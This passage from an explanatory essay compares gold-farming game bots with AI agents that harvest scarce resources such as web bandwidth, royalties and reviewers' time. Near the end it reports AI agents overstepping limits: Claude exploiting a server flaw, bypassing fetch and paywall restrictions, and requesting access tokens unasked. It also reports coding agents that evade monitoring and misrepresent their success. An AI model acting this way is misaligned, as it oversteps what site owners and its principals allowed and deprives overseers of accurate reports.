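A faction of agents called NZOA also tried to monopolise copper, stockpiling more than 17,000 units. The plan failed when the faction's leader went offline for 25 days and the leader's replacement could not keep the operation going. It might well have failed anyway, because a higher copper price would have encouraged others to mine more.

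Dark matter was easier to control. Extracting it took a machine that required rare materials from all five empires, and by mid-February only one agent had built it. That agent had a monopoly and was the third-richest player in the game. The difference fits the theory of open access.

### Taxes and trust

Since July, the game's empires have taxed players' income, property and sales, according to SpaceMolt's *The Site Got a Console. The Galaxy Got Bigger* (2026). The empires spend the revenue on public projects and in the markets, so these taxes are a weaker sink than Old School RuneScape's sales tax, most of which seems to have left the game permanently. Even payments for fuel and repairs go to the local station, whereas repair fees in World of Warcraft leave the economy.

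In response to the attack, Ironlight paid one empire 90 million credits for licences to build warships. Soon afterwards, that empire's stations had about 24 million more credits committed to buying goods. SpaceMolt could not trace every credit, but the timing suggests that part of the fee was already returning to miners and traders. A tax like this slows inflation only while the treasury holds the money.

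Owners with many accounts can also make prices less reliable. Station managers estimate a good's value from recent sales. If an owner sold ore from one account to another at ten times the usual price, a manager could conclude that ore had become valuable and offer too much for it. On 23 October, SpaceMolt's *Patch Notes* (2026) announced that price estimates would no longer count trades between characters with the same owner as independent. The change doesn't prove that anyone had distorted prices deliberately, and it works only if the developers can tell who owns which account.

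Deliveries create a similar problem, since an agent that agrees to carry somebody's goods can keep them. In November, the developers introduced stricter penalties for carriers that fail to deliver and let customers block unreliable ones. New carriers can take only two jobs at a time until they build up a record. Like RuneScape's restrictions on new accounts, this discourages carriers from cheating and starting again under another name.

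Agents can mislead each other without meaning to. One faction leader recruited members by promising a passive income of 314,000 credits an hour within weeks. According to SpaceMolt, the agent probably made up the figure by extrapolating from early mining profits.

### Why owners replace reasoning with scripts

The owner with about 200 accounts, who goes by Brocktree, gave an interview for SpaceMolt's *Operator Spotlight* (2026). On a normal day, about 160 of the accounts mined while 40 carried cargo. Brocktree made all the important decisions and had the agents carry them out, mostly through scripts that Claude had written. Several attempts to let an AI agent plan for the whole fleet had failed because there was too much for it to consider at once. Brocktree told newcomers that "scripts are cheaper than tokens". SpaceMolt says it hears the same from nearly every owner who expands.

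Running an agent on a script is much cheaper than having it consult a model at every step. The game advances every ten seconds, so an agent that consulted its model each time would make 8,640 calls a day, and 200 agents would make about 1.7 million. If each call cost a tenth of a cent, the owner would pay about $1,700 a day, while the entire server costs about $330 a month. A ship that carries ore back and forth on the same route rarely faces a new decision, so a script can fly it for almost nothing. The owner needs a model mainly to write the script and handle unexpected events.

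Scripts removed one limit on the size of Brocktree's fleet, but server bandwidth was another. The fleet was using about half of the game's monthly bandwidth, which burdened even players who never competed with it for ore. By July, Brocktree had parked the fleet while rebuilding it to send fewer requests. Most other players had apparently not noticed the fleet. Brocktree thought any one player could name perhaps three to five of the fleet's members.

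Newer models may be better at the planning that Brocktree kept for himself. One of SpaceMolt's developers later asked a single session of Claude Opus 5.5 to build and run a fleet of 154 ships without human help. It wrote the code, flew every ship and rose to eighth place in the game's wealth ranking, according to SpaceMolt's *Dispatches from the Void*. It then gave away 500,000 credits at a party for other agents. This is only one fleet, and the person behind it works on the game, so other owners might not do as well. But it shows that one AI agent can now manage a fleet about the size that Brocktree found too large for an agent.

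Agents also play by writing programs in *RuneBench*, a benchmark that tests them on tasks from RuneScape. They read guides to the game, write short programs and run them on a server that imitates the 2004 version. The tasks, which maxbittker lists by skill in *runebench*, include mining, woodcutting and cooking, and last 15 or 30 minutes.

The benchmark originally scored agents on how much experience they gained in the available time. The winners often repeated a simple routine with as few breaks as possible, like a gold-farming bot. Its creator wanted to reward exploration, so the score now depends on the 15 seconds in which an agent gains experience fastest. Successful agents then began moving to new places and changing methods as their skills improved, and the creator called models "incredible optimizers".

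This is good evidence that AI agents can find efficient ways to harvest, but their scores are a poor guide to how much they would earn. An agent that gains 100 points in its best 15 seconds is gaining points at a rate of 24,000 an hour. If it spends the first 20 minutes of a half-hour task reading and then keeps up that rate, it ends with 4,000 points. The small number of runs also makes comparisons between models unreliable, and each agent works alone, so none competes with others for the same rocks and trees.

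The conditions are also easier than in the real game. According to loopwork's *RS-SDK*, the software behind the benchmark, characters gain levels faster, can run without tiring and do not face the random events that once interrupted bots. Agents can share a public server, where they could in principle trade. Chat is off by default there because other players could use it to scam an agent or trick it into following their instructions.

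## Automated harvesting outside games

SpaceMolt's fleets used up bandwidth as well as ore, and automated harvesters now use up websites' bandwidth on a much larger scale. They also compete for space on blockchains, music royalties and academic reviewers' time. Most are not AI agents. Crawlers and trading bots are usually scripts, while AI-generated songs and papers mostly come from people who use AI as a tool.

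| Case | What is scarce | Who harvests it | Who pays | Main harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web crawling | Server capacity, engineers' time | Mostly scripts, some AI agents | Site owners and readers | Crowding |
| Blockchain trading | Room for transactions | Scripts | Other users of the network | Crowding |
| AI-generated songs | A fixed royalty pool | People using AI, plus scripts that play the songs | Musicians | Dilution |
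| Conference papers | Reviewers' time | People using AI | Reviewers and other authors | Crowding |

None of these cases involves a general rise in prices, so they can't settle whether bots cause inflation. They are more useful as evidence about crowding.

### Crawlers on Wikimedia's servers

A crawler is a program that visits web pages and copies them. Copying a Wikipedia article doesn't use it up, but servers can send only so much data at once, and the nonprofit that runs Wikipedia, the Wikimedia Foundation, relies on donations. Mueller, Danis and Lavagetto (2025), who work for the foundation, reported in *How crawlers impact the operations of the Wikimedia projects* that the total bandwidth used to download images, videos and other media had grown by 50% since January 2024. They attribute most of the growth to programs that collect images for training AI models.

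Crawlers also use more server resources per page than readers do. Wikimedia has two main data centres and five smaller ones that keep copies of recently requested pages close to readers, according to the IETF slides *Bot traffic at Wikimedia*. A popular article nearly always has a copy nearby. A crawler requests everything, including pages that nobody has opened for months, so its requests often go to a main data centre. Bots accounted for about 35% of page views but at least 65% of this resource-intensive traffic. Per page view, they caused about 3.4 times as much of it as people did.

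The extra load from bots does the most harm when reader traffic surges. When Jimmy Carter died in December 2024, so many people watched a video of his 1980 debate with Ronald Reagan that Wikimedia's network traffic doubled. A few of its connections filled up for about an hour, and some readers had to wait for pages. Bots had already used up some of the spare capacity, though they did not cause the surge. Suppose a connection can carry 100 units of traffic, readers normally use 40, and a big news event adds 50. The connection can carry those 90 units, but not the 20 more that crawlers add. On an ordinary day, readers and crawlers together would use only 60% of its capacity, so an engineer would see no problem.

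A more serious failure began on 7 May 2026, when scrapers (programs that extract data from websites) overloaded the Wikidata Query Service, a public tool for searching the database of facts behind Wikipedia. According to the engineers' log, Wikimedia Phabricator's *Investigate rdf-streaming-updater consumer failures in eqiad* (2026), the service started refusing requests, including those from the program that keeps its data up to date. Its data fell behind, which triggered a safeguard that slowed requests to Wikidata itself. At one point half of outside queries timed out and six servers were returning data more than 20 hours old, according to Novaknown's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Ran up a Bill* (2026).

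On Friday the engineers limited the most aggressive users, whom they had identified from a sample of one request in 128, but the outage lasted through the weekend. On Monday they went through the service's own logs and found a scraper that the sample had missed. Once they restricted it, the number of failed queries returned to normal. Such a sample counts requests rather than the work each request causes, so it could easily miss a scraper that sends fairly few but very demanding queries.

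The log does not include the names of the scrapers' operators. In October, Wikimedia said that agents operated by OpenAI might have contributed to the outage (Greig, 2026, in *Wikimedia Foundation*). The agents had crawled millions of pages and sent hundreds of thousands of data queries. OpenAI did not respond to Greig's request for comment. Without dates for the queries, it is hard to say how much of the May traffic came from these agents. Ordinary scrapers could have brought the service down by themselves.

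Unlike crawlers that only follow links, some of the agents tried, without success, to make a Wikimedia note-taking tool fetch data from other websites for them. A limit on page requests would not prevent this.

Smaller sites have also published figures, though these figures are less reliable. In a survey of museums, libraries and archives by the Engelberg Center, 39 of 43 respondents had seen traffic rise recently, and 27 of those blamed bots collecting AI training data. The survey's organisers warn that people with bot trouble were more likely to answer. PatronView's *99% of My Website Traffic Is Bots* (2026) reports 214 page loads by bots for every one by a human on a database of charity donors. Amazon's AI search crawler was crawling 117,000 pages a day, enough to cover the site's 1.5 million pages in about 13 days, and had never sent the site a visitor. The owner also counted 35,000 pages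 crawled by Anthropic for each visitor it referred.

Website owners have long tolerated search engine crawlers because they bring readers. A crawler that brings almost no readers is more like a bot in a crowded ore field, because its owner benefits while someone else pays for the servers.

### Limits and charges for crawlers

Wikimedia asks programs that download media files to use no more than two connections and 25 megabits per second. In a comment under the reprint of the article by Mueller and colleagues, an editor, HaeB, objected that Wikimedia had offered no bulk copy of its media collection for over a decade. The collection holds 144 million files. If the average file were 4 megabytes, copying them all at the permitted speed would take almost six years. An AI company that wants the images this year therefore has a strong reason to ignore the limit.

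Mueller replied that scrapers also take material that Wikimedia already offers in bulk. Companies that crawl the whole web prefer one tool that works everywhere to a special arrangement with each site. If that is right, a bulk copy of the images would help researchers a lot but might not reduce the load much.

Wikimedia also sells access through its Enterprise service, which packages the same public data in a form that is easier for large companies to use. Microsoft, Meta and Amazon are among the companies that now pay. Wikimedia Deutschland's *The Challenge of Generative AI* (2026) explains that Wikipedia copes easily with short peaks in traffic, but the constant stream of bot requests takes resources away from volunteers and readers. *Mining the commons* accepts that the deals can look like overdue cost recovery, but finds them uncomfortably close to enclosure, the fencing off of land that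 villagers once shared.

In the theory of open access, a charge works by making each harvester consider a cost it would otherwise impose on others. Here the charge is partly voluntary, since companies can still use the free website. A company has reason to pay only if it expects to be blocked or values the convenience. Wikimedia has announced which companies are paying but not how much traffic has moved off its free servers, so it's unclear whether the deals have reduced the load on those servers.

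Blocking is more forceful, but it can also shut out journalists, researchers and the Internet Archive, who, as Techdirt points out, depend on automated access to public pages too. Many of them could not pay for a commercial service. Site owners can make exceptions for crawlers they trust, but only if crawlers identify themselves honestly, as Wikimedia asked AI companies to do in October.

### Trading bots on blockchains

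A public blockchain is a shared record of transactions. Anyone can add a transaction for a fee, but each new block has limited room. Suppose a digital token costs $100 on one exchange and $105 on another on the same blockchain. The first bot to buy on the first exchange and sell on the second makes $5 and closes the price gap, which leaves no profit for the other bots that spotted it.

On Ethereum, one of the largest blockchains, bots can compete by offering extra payment to have their transactions go first. Rivals for a $5 profit may bid nearly $5, so most of the gain goes to whoever orders the transactions. This bidding need not cost anyone else much, but if the bots help to fill the blocks, everybody pays more, because Ethereum automatically raises its basic fee by 12.5% after each full block. Six full blocks in a row, which take a little over a minute, double the fee for a person sending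 an ordinary payment.

Where fees are very low and the order of transactions depends partly on luck, bots do better by trying repeatedly. If an attempt costs a tenth of a cent and anyone can compete, bot owners chasing a $5 profit will keep adding attempts until they have spent roughly $5 between them. That pays for about 5,000 attempts, of which only one succeeds. Halving the fee would double the number of attempts. Cheaper bots made the herb field less productive for the same reason. If a network adds capacity to lower fees for its users, bots may fill much of the new space with failed attempts.

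Flashbots, a company that builds auctions for these trades, estimated in *MEV and the Limits of Scaling* (2025) that such bots used more than half of the capacity of some leading low-fee networks while paying less than a tenth of the fees. At those shares, other users paid at least nine times as much as the bots for the same space. Flashbots has a commercial interest in the subject, since it offers a remedy. Bots send it their bids privately, and only the winner's trade goes into a block, so the bots compete just as hard but their losing bids take up no space that others could use.

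All of this works without AI agents. The bots run fixed programs that react far faster than a large AI model could, although an owner might well use AI to write those programs.

### AI-generated songs and the royalty pool

The French streaming service Deezer has counted fully AI-generated songs since the start of 2025. Its report *28% of all music delivered to streaming is now fully AI-generated* (2025) says it was receiving over 30,000 a day by that September. *AI-generated tracks now represent 44% of all new uploaded music* (2026) gives a figure of nearly 75,000 a day for April 2026. Deezer's *AI music has surpassed 50% of new music uploads* (2026), published in July, puts the number at nearly 90,000, though the 50% in the title refers to peak days. The first two reports imply that other uploads rose from about 77,000 a day in September to 95,000 in April, so the AI songs have added to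 ordinary music rather than replacing it.

Few people listen to AI-generated songs. In October, *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (Wendel, 2026) put their share of Deezer's streams at 1–3%. Up to 85% of the streams they received in 2025 were fraudulent. In a typical fraud, scripted accounts play a song repeatedly to collect royalties. Using AI to make the song is separate from using bots to play it, and only the plays take money from anyone.

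Fraudsters could use ordinary songs, but AI lets them produce thousands cheaply. A million fake plays would be much harder to notice if they were spread over 10,000 songs, at a hundred plays each, than if they all went to one unknown song. A gold farm is likewise harder to spot if it spreads its sales over many characters.

Most streaming services pay a song's owners in proportion to its share of all streams, as AI Productivity's *Deezer* explains. Suppose a service has €485,000 to pay out for a month, and listeners play songs by human musicians 97 million times. Each stream earns 0.5 cents. If AI-generated songs then get another 3 million streams, or 3% of the new total, the pool doesn't grow, so each of the 100 million streams earns 0.485 cents. A singer with a million streams gets €4,850 instead of €5,000, and the people who uploaded the AI songs get €14,550.

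Deezer leaves fraudulent streams out of the calculation when it detects them. If 85% of the AI streams are fraudulent and Deezer catches them all, only 450,000 of the 3 million count. Each stream then earns about 0.498 cents, and the singer gets €4,977, a loss of €23 instead of €150.

This is the closest of the four cases to inflation. Each stream is a claim on a fixed amount of money, much as each coin in a game is a claim on the goods for sale, and bots that add claims make the existing ones worth less. But listeners pay the same subscription as before, so musicians bear the whole loss. A musician who earns less this month can't easily tell whether the cause is bots or a song losing popularity.

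Deezer can count only the fraud it finds. If some bots imitate human listeners well enough, their plays are counted in the supposedly honest 15% and still earn royalties. The example therefore assumes perfect detection, and the true loss is between €23 and €150 if AI songs get 3% of streams. Bots that play songs by people would add to the loss.

Deezer also keeps AI-generated songs out of its recommendations and its editors' playlists, and had excluded more than 42 million of them by August 2026. This may explain their low share of streams, but most new songs by unknown artists get few listeners anyway. Nobody has published a comparison with a service that recommends AI songs freely. In April, Deezer stopped storing high-resolution versions of AI-generated songs, a small sign that the uploads cost it money even when no one plays them.

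By the end of 2026, Deezer plans to let users remove AI-generated music from their search results. In a survey that Deezer commissioned, 45% of streaming users wanted to be able to filter it out. Respondents also heard two AI-generated songs and one by humans, and 97% could not tell which was which. If passing meant labelling all three correctly, people did worse than chance, since tossing a coin for each song would succeed one time in eight. Some of the AI songs must have sounded more human than the real one. Listeners therefore depend on Deezer's label, as buyers of "ethical" gold depended on the seller's claim.

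Deezer quotes a forecast, from a study it took part in, that nearly a quarter of creators' income could be at risk by 2028. Fraud on the present scale could not cause a loss that large. Real customers would have to choose AI music over musicians' work, and a fraud detector can't prevent that kind of competition. Deezer also licenses its detection tool to other companies, so it benefits if the industry takes the threat seriously.

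### Papers and reviewers' time

STOC, one of the main conferences in theoretical computer science, received about 800 papers in each of 2025 and 2026. It lists 1,665 for 2027. The committee that selects the papers has 99 members. If each paper needs three reviews and the members wrote them all, the work would rise from about 24 reviews per person to 50. Outside reviewers do some of it, but their time is limited too.

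The committee had expected the increase in submissions. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* forecast 1,200–1,600, perhaps many more without new rules, because AI has made it much easier to write a paper on an important problem without understanding it. Two related conferences, SODA and ITCS, had just grown by 50% and 66%. ICLR, a large machine learning conference, went from 12,000 papers in 2025 to 20,000 in 2026 and 60,000 for 2027.

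Submissions grew at several conferences, so the cause is probably not specific to STOC, but the totals don't separate careless papers from good ones. Some of the extra papers probably come from established researchers who now finish more projects. Feige (2026) writes in *A track system for handling submissions to competitive TCS conferences* that papers produced almost entirely by AI, and as good as those at major conferences, are becoming more common. Such a paper benefits its readers whoever wrote it, but it also competes with other authors' papers for acceptance. If a conference has room for 200 talks, the chance of acceptance falls from 25% with 800 submissions to 12% with 1,665.

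Feige also notes that AI can make reviewing faster and better, so reviewers' time is less fixed than the number of herbs in a game field. If AI let each reviewer handle twice as many papers, STOC could cope with this year's growth, but not with a tripling like ICLR's. The new rules allow both authors and reviewers to use AI, as long as reviewers use it to support their own judgment.

STOC allows each author at most five submissions. The limit did not keep the total below the top of the forecast, but the total might have been higher without it. The limit restrains only people who would otherwise submit more than five papers, so it would not stop a thousand newcomers from submitting one each. The public list of submissions includes names, so someone could count how many authors have exactly five papers. A large cluster at five would suggest that the limit was holding people back.

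STOC also requires authors to record a 20–30 minute video about each paper, according to its call for papers. This adds the same work to every submission, like the quests that Jagex wanted each new account to complete before it could trap chinchompas. A researcher who spent a year on a proof will hardly mind, but somebody who generated five papers in a week would need to learn each one well enough to talk about it for 20 minutes, or at least to read out a script convincingly. Watching all the videos would take the committee around 700 hours, so reviewers can watch them only when they have doubts.

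ICLR calls its caps a rate limit, the same term engineers use for crawlers. It allows 20 papers per author, but only one from anyone who has never published at a major conference in the field. The lower cap makes recruiting unknown co-authors a less useful way around the limit, and it resembles RuneScape's restrictions on new accounts. Submissions tripled despite the caps. The caps also let an established author submit 20 mediocre papers while preventing a beginner from submitting two good ones.

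Other organisers have tried to check how people wrote their papers. NeurIPS, another machine learning conference, found so many apparent violations of its AI policy among its 2026 position papers (which argue for a viewpoint) that it could no longer rely on authors' declarations. It now asks authors whose papers show heavy AI involvement for evidence of how they produced them. This moves some of the work from reviewers to authors, though someone still has to read the evidence.

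SocArXiv, a website where social scientists post papers before publication, turned away most papers about AI for around three months from November 2025, as its director, Cohen (2026), explains. The pause gave the moderators some relief and time to write a policy. But the filter was crude because it went by topic, so a careful study of AI models had to wait while an AI-written paper about marriage or voting could still be submitted.

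## Where AI agents differ from gold-farming bots

Gold-farming bots did their damage under particular conditions, such as cheap accounts and ore that anyone could mine. AI agents meet several of these conditions today, but the one behind general inflation is mostly missing:

| Condition | Gold-farming bots | AI agents in late 2026 | Likely effect of agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harvesting creates money | Yes for monsters' coins, no for ore | Hardly ever | Little general inflation |
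| Adding a harvester is cheap | Yes | Yes, though a model costs more to run than a script | Crowding |
| Anyone may harvest | Yes, with an account | On much of the web, but seldom for goods that have owners | Crowding in some places only |
| Other people bear the costs | Yes | Often, where access is free | Overuse |
| Owners answer for harm | Rarely | Only if someone can trace the agent | Depends on the case |

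Killing a monster in a game creates coins, but an AI agent that sells data or designs on the internet earns money that somebody else already had, as a miner does by selling ore. Banks create most of the money in a real economy. Agents might lead people to spend it faster, but a central bank can raise interest rates if prices start rising too fast. Bitcoin does pay new coins to the computers that maintain its records, but the work gets harder when more computers join, so extra computers don't speed up the creation of coins for long.

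Agents are cheap to add because software is easy to copy. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) points out that a developer can spread the cost of training a model over millions of copies. Each copy still needs computing power, but for a while some owners paid little for it. Axios' *The AI agent buffet is closed* (2026) reports that Anthropic's $20-a-month subscriptions let heavy users run costly agents at a flat price, sometimes around the clock, like bots on a monthly game subscription. Computing power is limited, so heavy users could leave less for everyone else. By April, Anthropic had capped use at busy times and was pushing developers to pay for what they used.

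Most things in an economy are not open to all. An agent has to pay for a hotel room, for example, which gives its user a reason to consider whether the room is worth having. Open access is more common for things that people give away, such as web pages, free appointments and the time of public officials. Agents are most likely to behave like bots gathering herbs in a game when they seek these free things.

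A large AI company can't hide behind disposable or stolen accounts as easily as bot owners could, but a website often can't tell whose agent is visiting. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) notes that courts and contracts depend on people and firms having legal identities, and that agents have no comparable system. One solution is to make a registered person or company liable for everything an agent does. But courts seldom hold people responsible for what they could not foresee, and it is hard to foresee what an agent will do when told to "go make $1 million".

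Hadfield and Koh also consider making the agent itself a legal person, like a corporation, with assets that a court could seize. If such an agent held $100 and did $10,000 of damage, the victim would recover $100 and the owner could start another agent. *The Agent Economy* (2026) goes further and proposes agents with their own cryptocurrency wallets and with identities independent of any human operator. These agents would build reputations from verifiable records of their work. A reputation would give an established agent something to lose, but it would hardly restrain one that can easily start again under a new name.

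### What agents do with the things they gather

A gold farm sells nearly everything it gathers, so the ore it gathers lowers the price of ore. Many AI agents instead use what they gather to answer a question or finish a job, so they add nothing to the supply. An agent that shops for its user may add to demand, which would raise prices if many agents tried to buy the same thing.

Game companies forbid farming bots, whereas most AI agents have at least their user's permission. But the resource's owner may never have agreed, and permission doesn't prevent crowding. Suppose 100 people each need one of 100 free appointments at a clinic, and each person's agent books three to keep its options open. The first 34 agents take every appointment and the other 66 people get nothing, even though no agent broke a rule or sold anything. Lee, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies*,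 worry that agents with well-off users could monopolise appointments, and suggest that platforms cap each agent's share or use priority queues.

An agent service may also have millions of users, so a website that blocks it shuts out people who only wanted an answer. But a shared service can make fewer requests than separate agents would. If 10,000 people ask about the same news story, a service that keeps a copy of the article needs to fetch it only once instead of 10,000 times.

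Users usually decide when to send an AI agent, and they have no more reason than a bot owner to consider the effect on everyone else. If a few AI companies decided how many agents to send instead, there would be less crowding than with free entry, as there is when the herb field has only a few owners.

Jagex could end free trade in RuneScape because it controlled every rule of the game's economy. No company has that control over a real economy. An AI company has similar power over the agents on its own service, because it can limit all of them at once, but not over models that anyone can download and modify.

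### Agents that adapt and agents that act alike

A script repeats the same routine until its owner changes it. Lee and colleagues treat scripted trading programs as an extension of the firms that run them, since the patterns the programs produce result from the firms' choices. An AI agent can make some of these choices itself, so it may adapt faster when a game company changes its rules. Suppose a game changes its rules every 30 days and a bot owner needs 21 days to rewrite the script. The bots then work for 9 days out of 30, while an agent that finds a new method within a day works for at least 29.

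Agents that run on the same model may also make the same mistake at the same time. Suppose each of 200 agents has a 2% chance on any day of malfunctioning and continually resending a failed request to a website. If they malfunction independently, about four will do so on a typical day, and there will rarely be more than ten. If they all react alike, all 200 will malfunction together about one day in 50. A website that can handle ten malfunctioning agents would usually cope if they failed independently, but it would be overloaded when all 200 failed at once.

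Hadfield and Koh make this point about the whole economy, where matching errors do not cancel out. They cite the "flash crash" of 2010, in which shares lost about $1 trillion in value in 15 minutes and automated trading probably made the fall worse. But a shared model also lets the developer correct all 200 agents with one update.

Unlike scripted bots, AI agents can negotiate. This could prevent a wasteful race for the same appointment, but it could also help sellers keep prices high. In experiments, pricing programs have learned to keep prices above the competitive level even without negotiating, and Hadfield and Koh also cite evidence from German petrol stations that adopted automated pricing in 2017. If agents that mined ore learned to hold some back, ore could become more expensive instead of cheaper. But they would have to keep newcomers out. A faction in SpaceMolt failed to corner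 the market in copper, which anyone could mine.

### Would agents share scarce things well or badly?

*Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) makes a good case that agents could share some scarce things better than people do. In one example, two people want the same holiday accommodation on the same date. Their agents negotiate, and one gives way in return for a payment in a currency made for agents, which it can spend later on something its user cares about more. People could do this already, but few would bother to negotiate with a stranger over a hotel room.

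For shared resources such as computing time, Tomašev and colleagues propose auctions in which every user's agent starts with the same amount of the currency. They take the idea from the philosopher Ronald Dworkin, who considered a division fair if nobody would prefer another person's purchases and leftover money to their own. The owner of a herb field could use such an auction to sell 40 permits and turn everyone else away. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that a more capable agent may get more out of the same budget, and that people without agents would be left out.

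Agents are also most likely to cause inflation under their plan. Suppose 1,000 people each receive 100 credits a month to bid for 10,000 hours of computing. An hour costs 10 credits, and each person gets 10 hours. If someone opens 1,000 fake accounts, the number of credits doubles while the number of hours stays the same, so an hour costs 20 credits. Each real person then gets 5 hours, and the cheat gets 5,000. To prevent this, Tomašev and colleagues suggest requiring proof that each claimant is a unique human, for example through an iris scan or links to people already verified.

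A separate currency could also shield the ordinary economy from a crash among agents, as long as regulators controlled its exchange for ordinary money. Game companies have tried to control such exchanges since the late 1990s, but players still buy gold. If the agents' credits bought something as useful as computing time, people would have a strong reason to trade them too. Tomašev and colleagues expect that without deliberate design, agents will join the ordinary economy, and argue that no single organisation could prevent this.

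One reason for pessimism is that agents can serve their users faithfully and still come into conflict because the users want different things, as Hammond and colleagues point out. More obedient agents would not have helped at the clinic, because every agent there was already doing its best for its user.

Hadfield and Koh describe a more extreme possibility, from a 2023 model by the economists Ely and Szentes in which machines can produce either goods for people or copies of themselves. A few "mutant" machines multiply faster than the rest, and market participants can't reliably tell them apart. For example, if one machine in 1,000 were a mutant, ordinary machines only replaced themselves, and the number of mutants grew by 10% a year, 93% of the machines would be mutants after 100 years. In the model, machines eventually produce only more machines, and human consumption falls to zero.

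A gold farm doesn't grow like this, because its owner has to pay for each new account and stops adding them when they are no longer profitable. Most AI agents likewise depend on someone to pay for their computing power. The model would become more relevant if agents with their own wallets could earn money and spend it on copies of themselves.

The optimistic case is stronger for resources that somebody owns, such as computing time, because the owner can auction them and exclude the losing bidders. Nobody can do that for the whole web. Researchers have also had little chance to test either case. Lee and colleagues argue that no existing system combines agents with their own objectives, shared rules, real autonomy and a large population that interacts over time.

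### Does almost any goal give an agent a reason to acquire resources?

A gold farm gathers resources because its owner wants a profit. An advanced AI agent might gather them even if nobody told it to, because almost any goal is easier to achieve with more money, computing power or information. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro and the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the best-known versions of this argument, usually called instrumental convergence.

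The main objection is that an agent may have some reason to acquire more resources, but not enough to justify the cost. Suppose an agent can send out copies of itself to look for a document worth $10 to its user, and each copy has an independent 50% chance of finding it. With ten copies, at least one will find it 99.9% of the time. An eleventh would succeed where the first ten failed only about once in 2,000 attempts, so adding it is worth about half a cent. If each copy costs a cent to run, the agent should send nine. Even if each costs a hundredth of a cent, the agent should send only sixteen.

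The argument is stronger for goals that have no natural limit. An agent told to make as much money as possible benefits from running another copy whenever that copy earns more than it costs. A bot owner has the same goal, so such an agent would probably behave much like a gold farm. Hadfield and Koh add that developers can't be sure what goal an agent has learned in training, so a task that seems limited to the person assigning it may not be limited in practice.

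Scaring off buyers can stop a gold farm because a bot owner who can't sell gold at a profit closes the farm. A fall in the resale price of data would not stop an AI agent that gathers the data to finish a job, since the agent doesn't need a buyer.

Agents with modest goals can still exhaust a resource if there are enough of them. In one of the fishing experiments, agents that took exactly what they needed preserved a large lake but ran down a smaller one. If a million agents each send nine copies to the same free archive, the archive receives nine million visits, even though no agent takes more than its job requires.

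### Do authorised agents keep to limits?

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which its Claude models overstepped on real websites. Claude used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server and submitted a sensitive form it should have left alone. It also worked around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get around limits in its own tool for fetching pages. Anthropic says the cases had minimal real-world impact. It has cut off live web access for its internal evaluations, as Southern (2026) reported in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*.

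It can be hard to tell whether an agent has evaded a charge. *Anthropic's Claude bypassed a paywall to access Georgia voter data without authorization* (Curi and Isenstadt, 2026) reported that Claude had obtained total vote counts from the US state of Georgia for an internal statistics project. Anthropic's spokesperson said that the model had requested a token, without being asked to, to query a dashboard whose data normally costs money, according to Kanchwala's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Paywall To Pull Georgia Vote-Count Data Without Authorisation*. Georgia officials disputed this and said the information was free on the state's public Data Hub, according to Tech Times' *Anthropic's Claude AI Reached Georgia's Election Data* (2026). If the officials are right, the state lost no money, but Claude still requested access without being told to.

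Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, examined 8,600 real sessions with programming agents. In about 2% of sessions, the agent made a severe attempt to evade monitoring, and in about 2% it seriously misrepresented its success. Some agents added code to a project's main version without permission or falsely claimed that a reviewing agent had approved their work. At these rates, someone running 200 agents for one session each per day could expect about four severe cases of each kind daily. These agents were writing software rather than gathering a scarce resource, but a quota that relies on agents to report their own use would be vulnerable to similar misreporting.

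Tests may make agents look worse than they are. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared agents' behavior in OpenAI's tests and in real use when they met warnings, restrictions or obstacles. All six models did better in real use. Telling an agent that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for changed the results substantially, in opposite directions depending on whether the explanation was correct. Test failures are therefore a poor basis for estimating everyday misconduct. The Georgia case and the programming sessions came from actual work, however, so the gap between tests and real use does not account for them.

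The agents that overstepped also seem to have had a different motive from a gold farmer's. Claude models broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests earlier in 2026, but Anthropic judged that they were still trying to solve the exercises they had been given. Each incident involved a single copy of Claude that did not try to coordinate with other agents. One model still attacked when Anthropic edited the record of the exercise to make it clearer that the target was real.

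A gold farm makes money by breaking the same rule on as many accounts as it can, so giving it a permitted way to gather more would only increase its harvest. An AI agent that breaks a rule only because the rule blocks its job might stop if it had a permitted way to finish, such as a bulk copy of the data or a person to ask.

### Which remedies from games carry over

Reliable identification would probably help most, because quotas and bans both depend on it. Tomašev and colleagues suggest digital credentials that other agents can check and regulators can revoke. But an identity check shows who opened an account, not necessarily who uses it. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Reportedly Moves Tightens Rules After Chinese Firms Bypass Claude Ban* reports that companies including Ant Financial and ByteDance allegedly kept using Claude through overseas subsidiaries and cloud services. Requiring proof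 that each account belongs to a different human leaves a similar gap, because people can sell their access. If a monthly allowance of computing is worth $10 and some people would sell theirs for $2, someone running a farm of agents has a reason to buy as many as possible.

Quotas and prices can both prevent overuse, but they favour different harvesters. In the herb field, an entry fee of 40 coins an hour would limit the number of bots to 40, which produces the largest surplus. Each bot would collect 60 coins an hour, just enough to cover the fee and its running cost of 20. But people who need 50 coins an hour would have to pay the fee too, so they would leave once the field had more than ten harvesters, and only bots would remain. The fee would raise 1,600 coins an hour, which the field's owner could share among the people who left.

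A limit of 40 permits, at most one per verified person, would keep the field just as productive and give people a better chance of working there. Some people would rent their permits to bot owners, but they would at least be paid. Quotas therefore suit free services meant for people, such as clinic appointments, while prices suit computing time and bulk data, where it matters less who the customer is. Either can fail if an agent finds a way around it, so the server has to enforce the quota or price rather than rely on an instruction to the agent.

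Sinks are much less useful outside games, because most agents don't create money that anyone needs to remove. In a real economy, as in SpaceMolt, a sales tax mostly moves money to a government, which spends it again. But a currency made for agents would need a sink, since each monthly allowance would add to the supply. The simplest sink would be an expiry date. If every credit expired after a month, the total could never exceed one month's allowances, although fake accounts could still raise that limit.

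Bans work best against an owner who can't easily return. An AI company with millions of customers has a lot to lose if major websites refuse its agents, but an anonymous owner with a downloaded model can start again the same day. Permanent bans can also be too harsh, and Hadfield and Koh ask whether an agent that broke a contract by accident should stay on a blacklist forever. When the fault is in the model, banning one agent does little, because thousands of copies may make the same mistake until the developer fixes the model.
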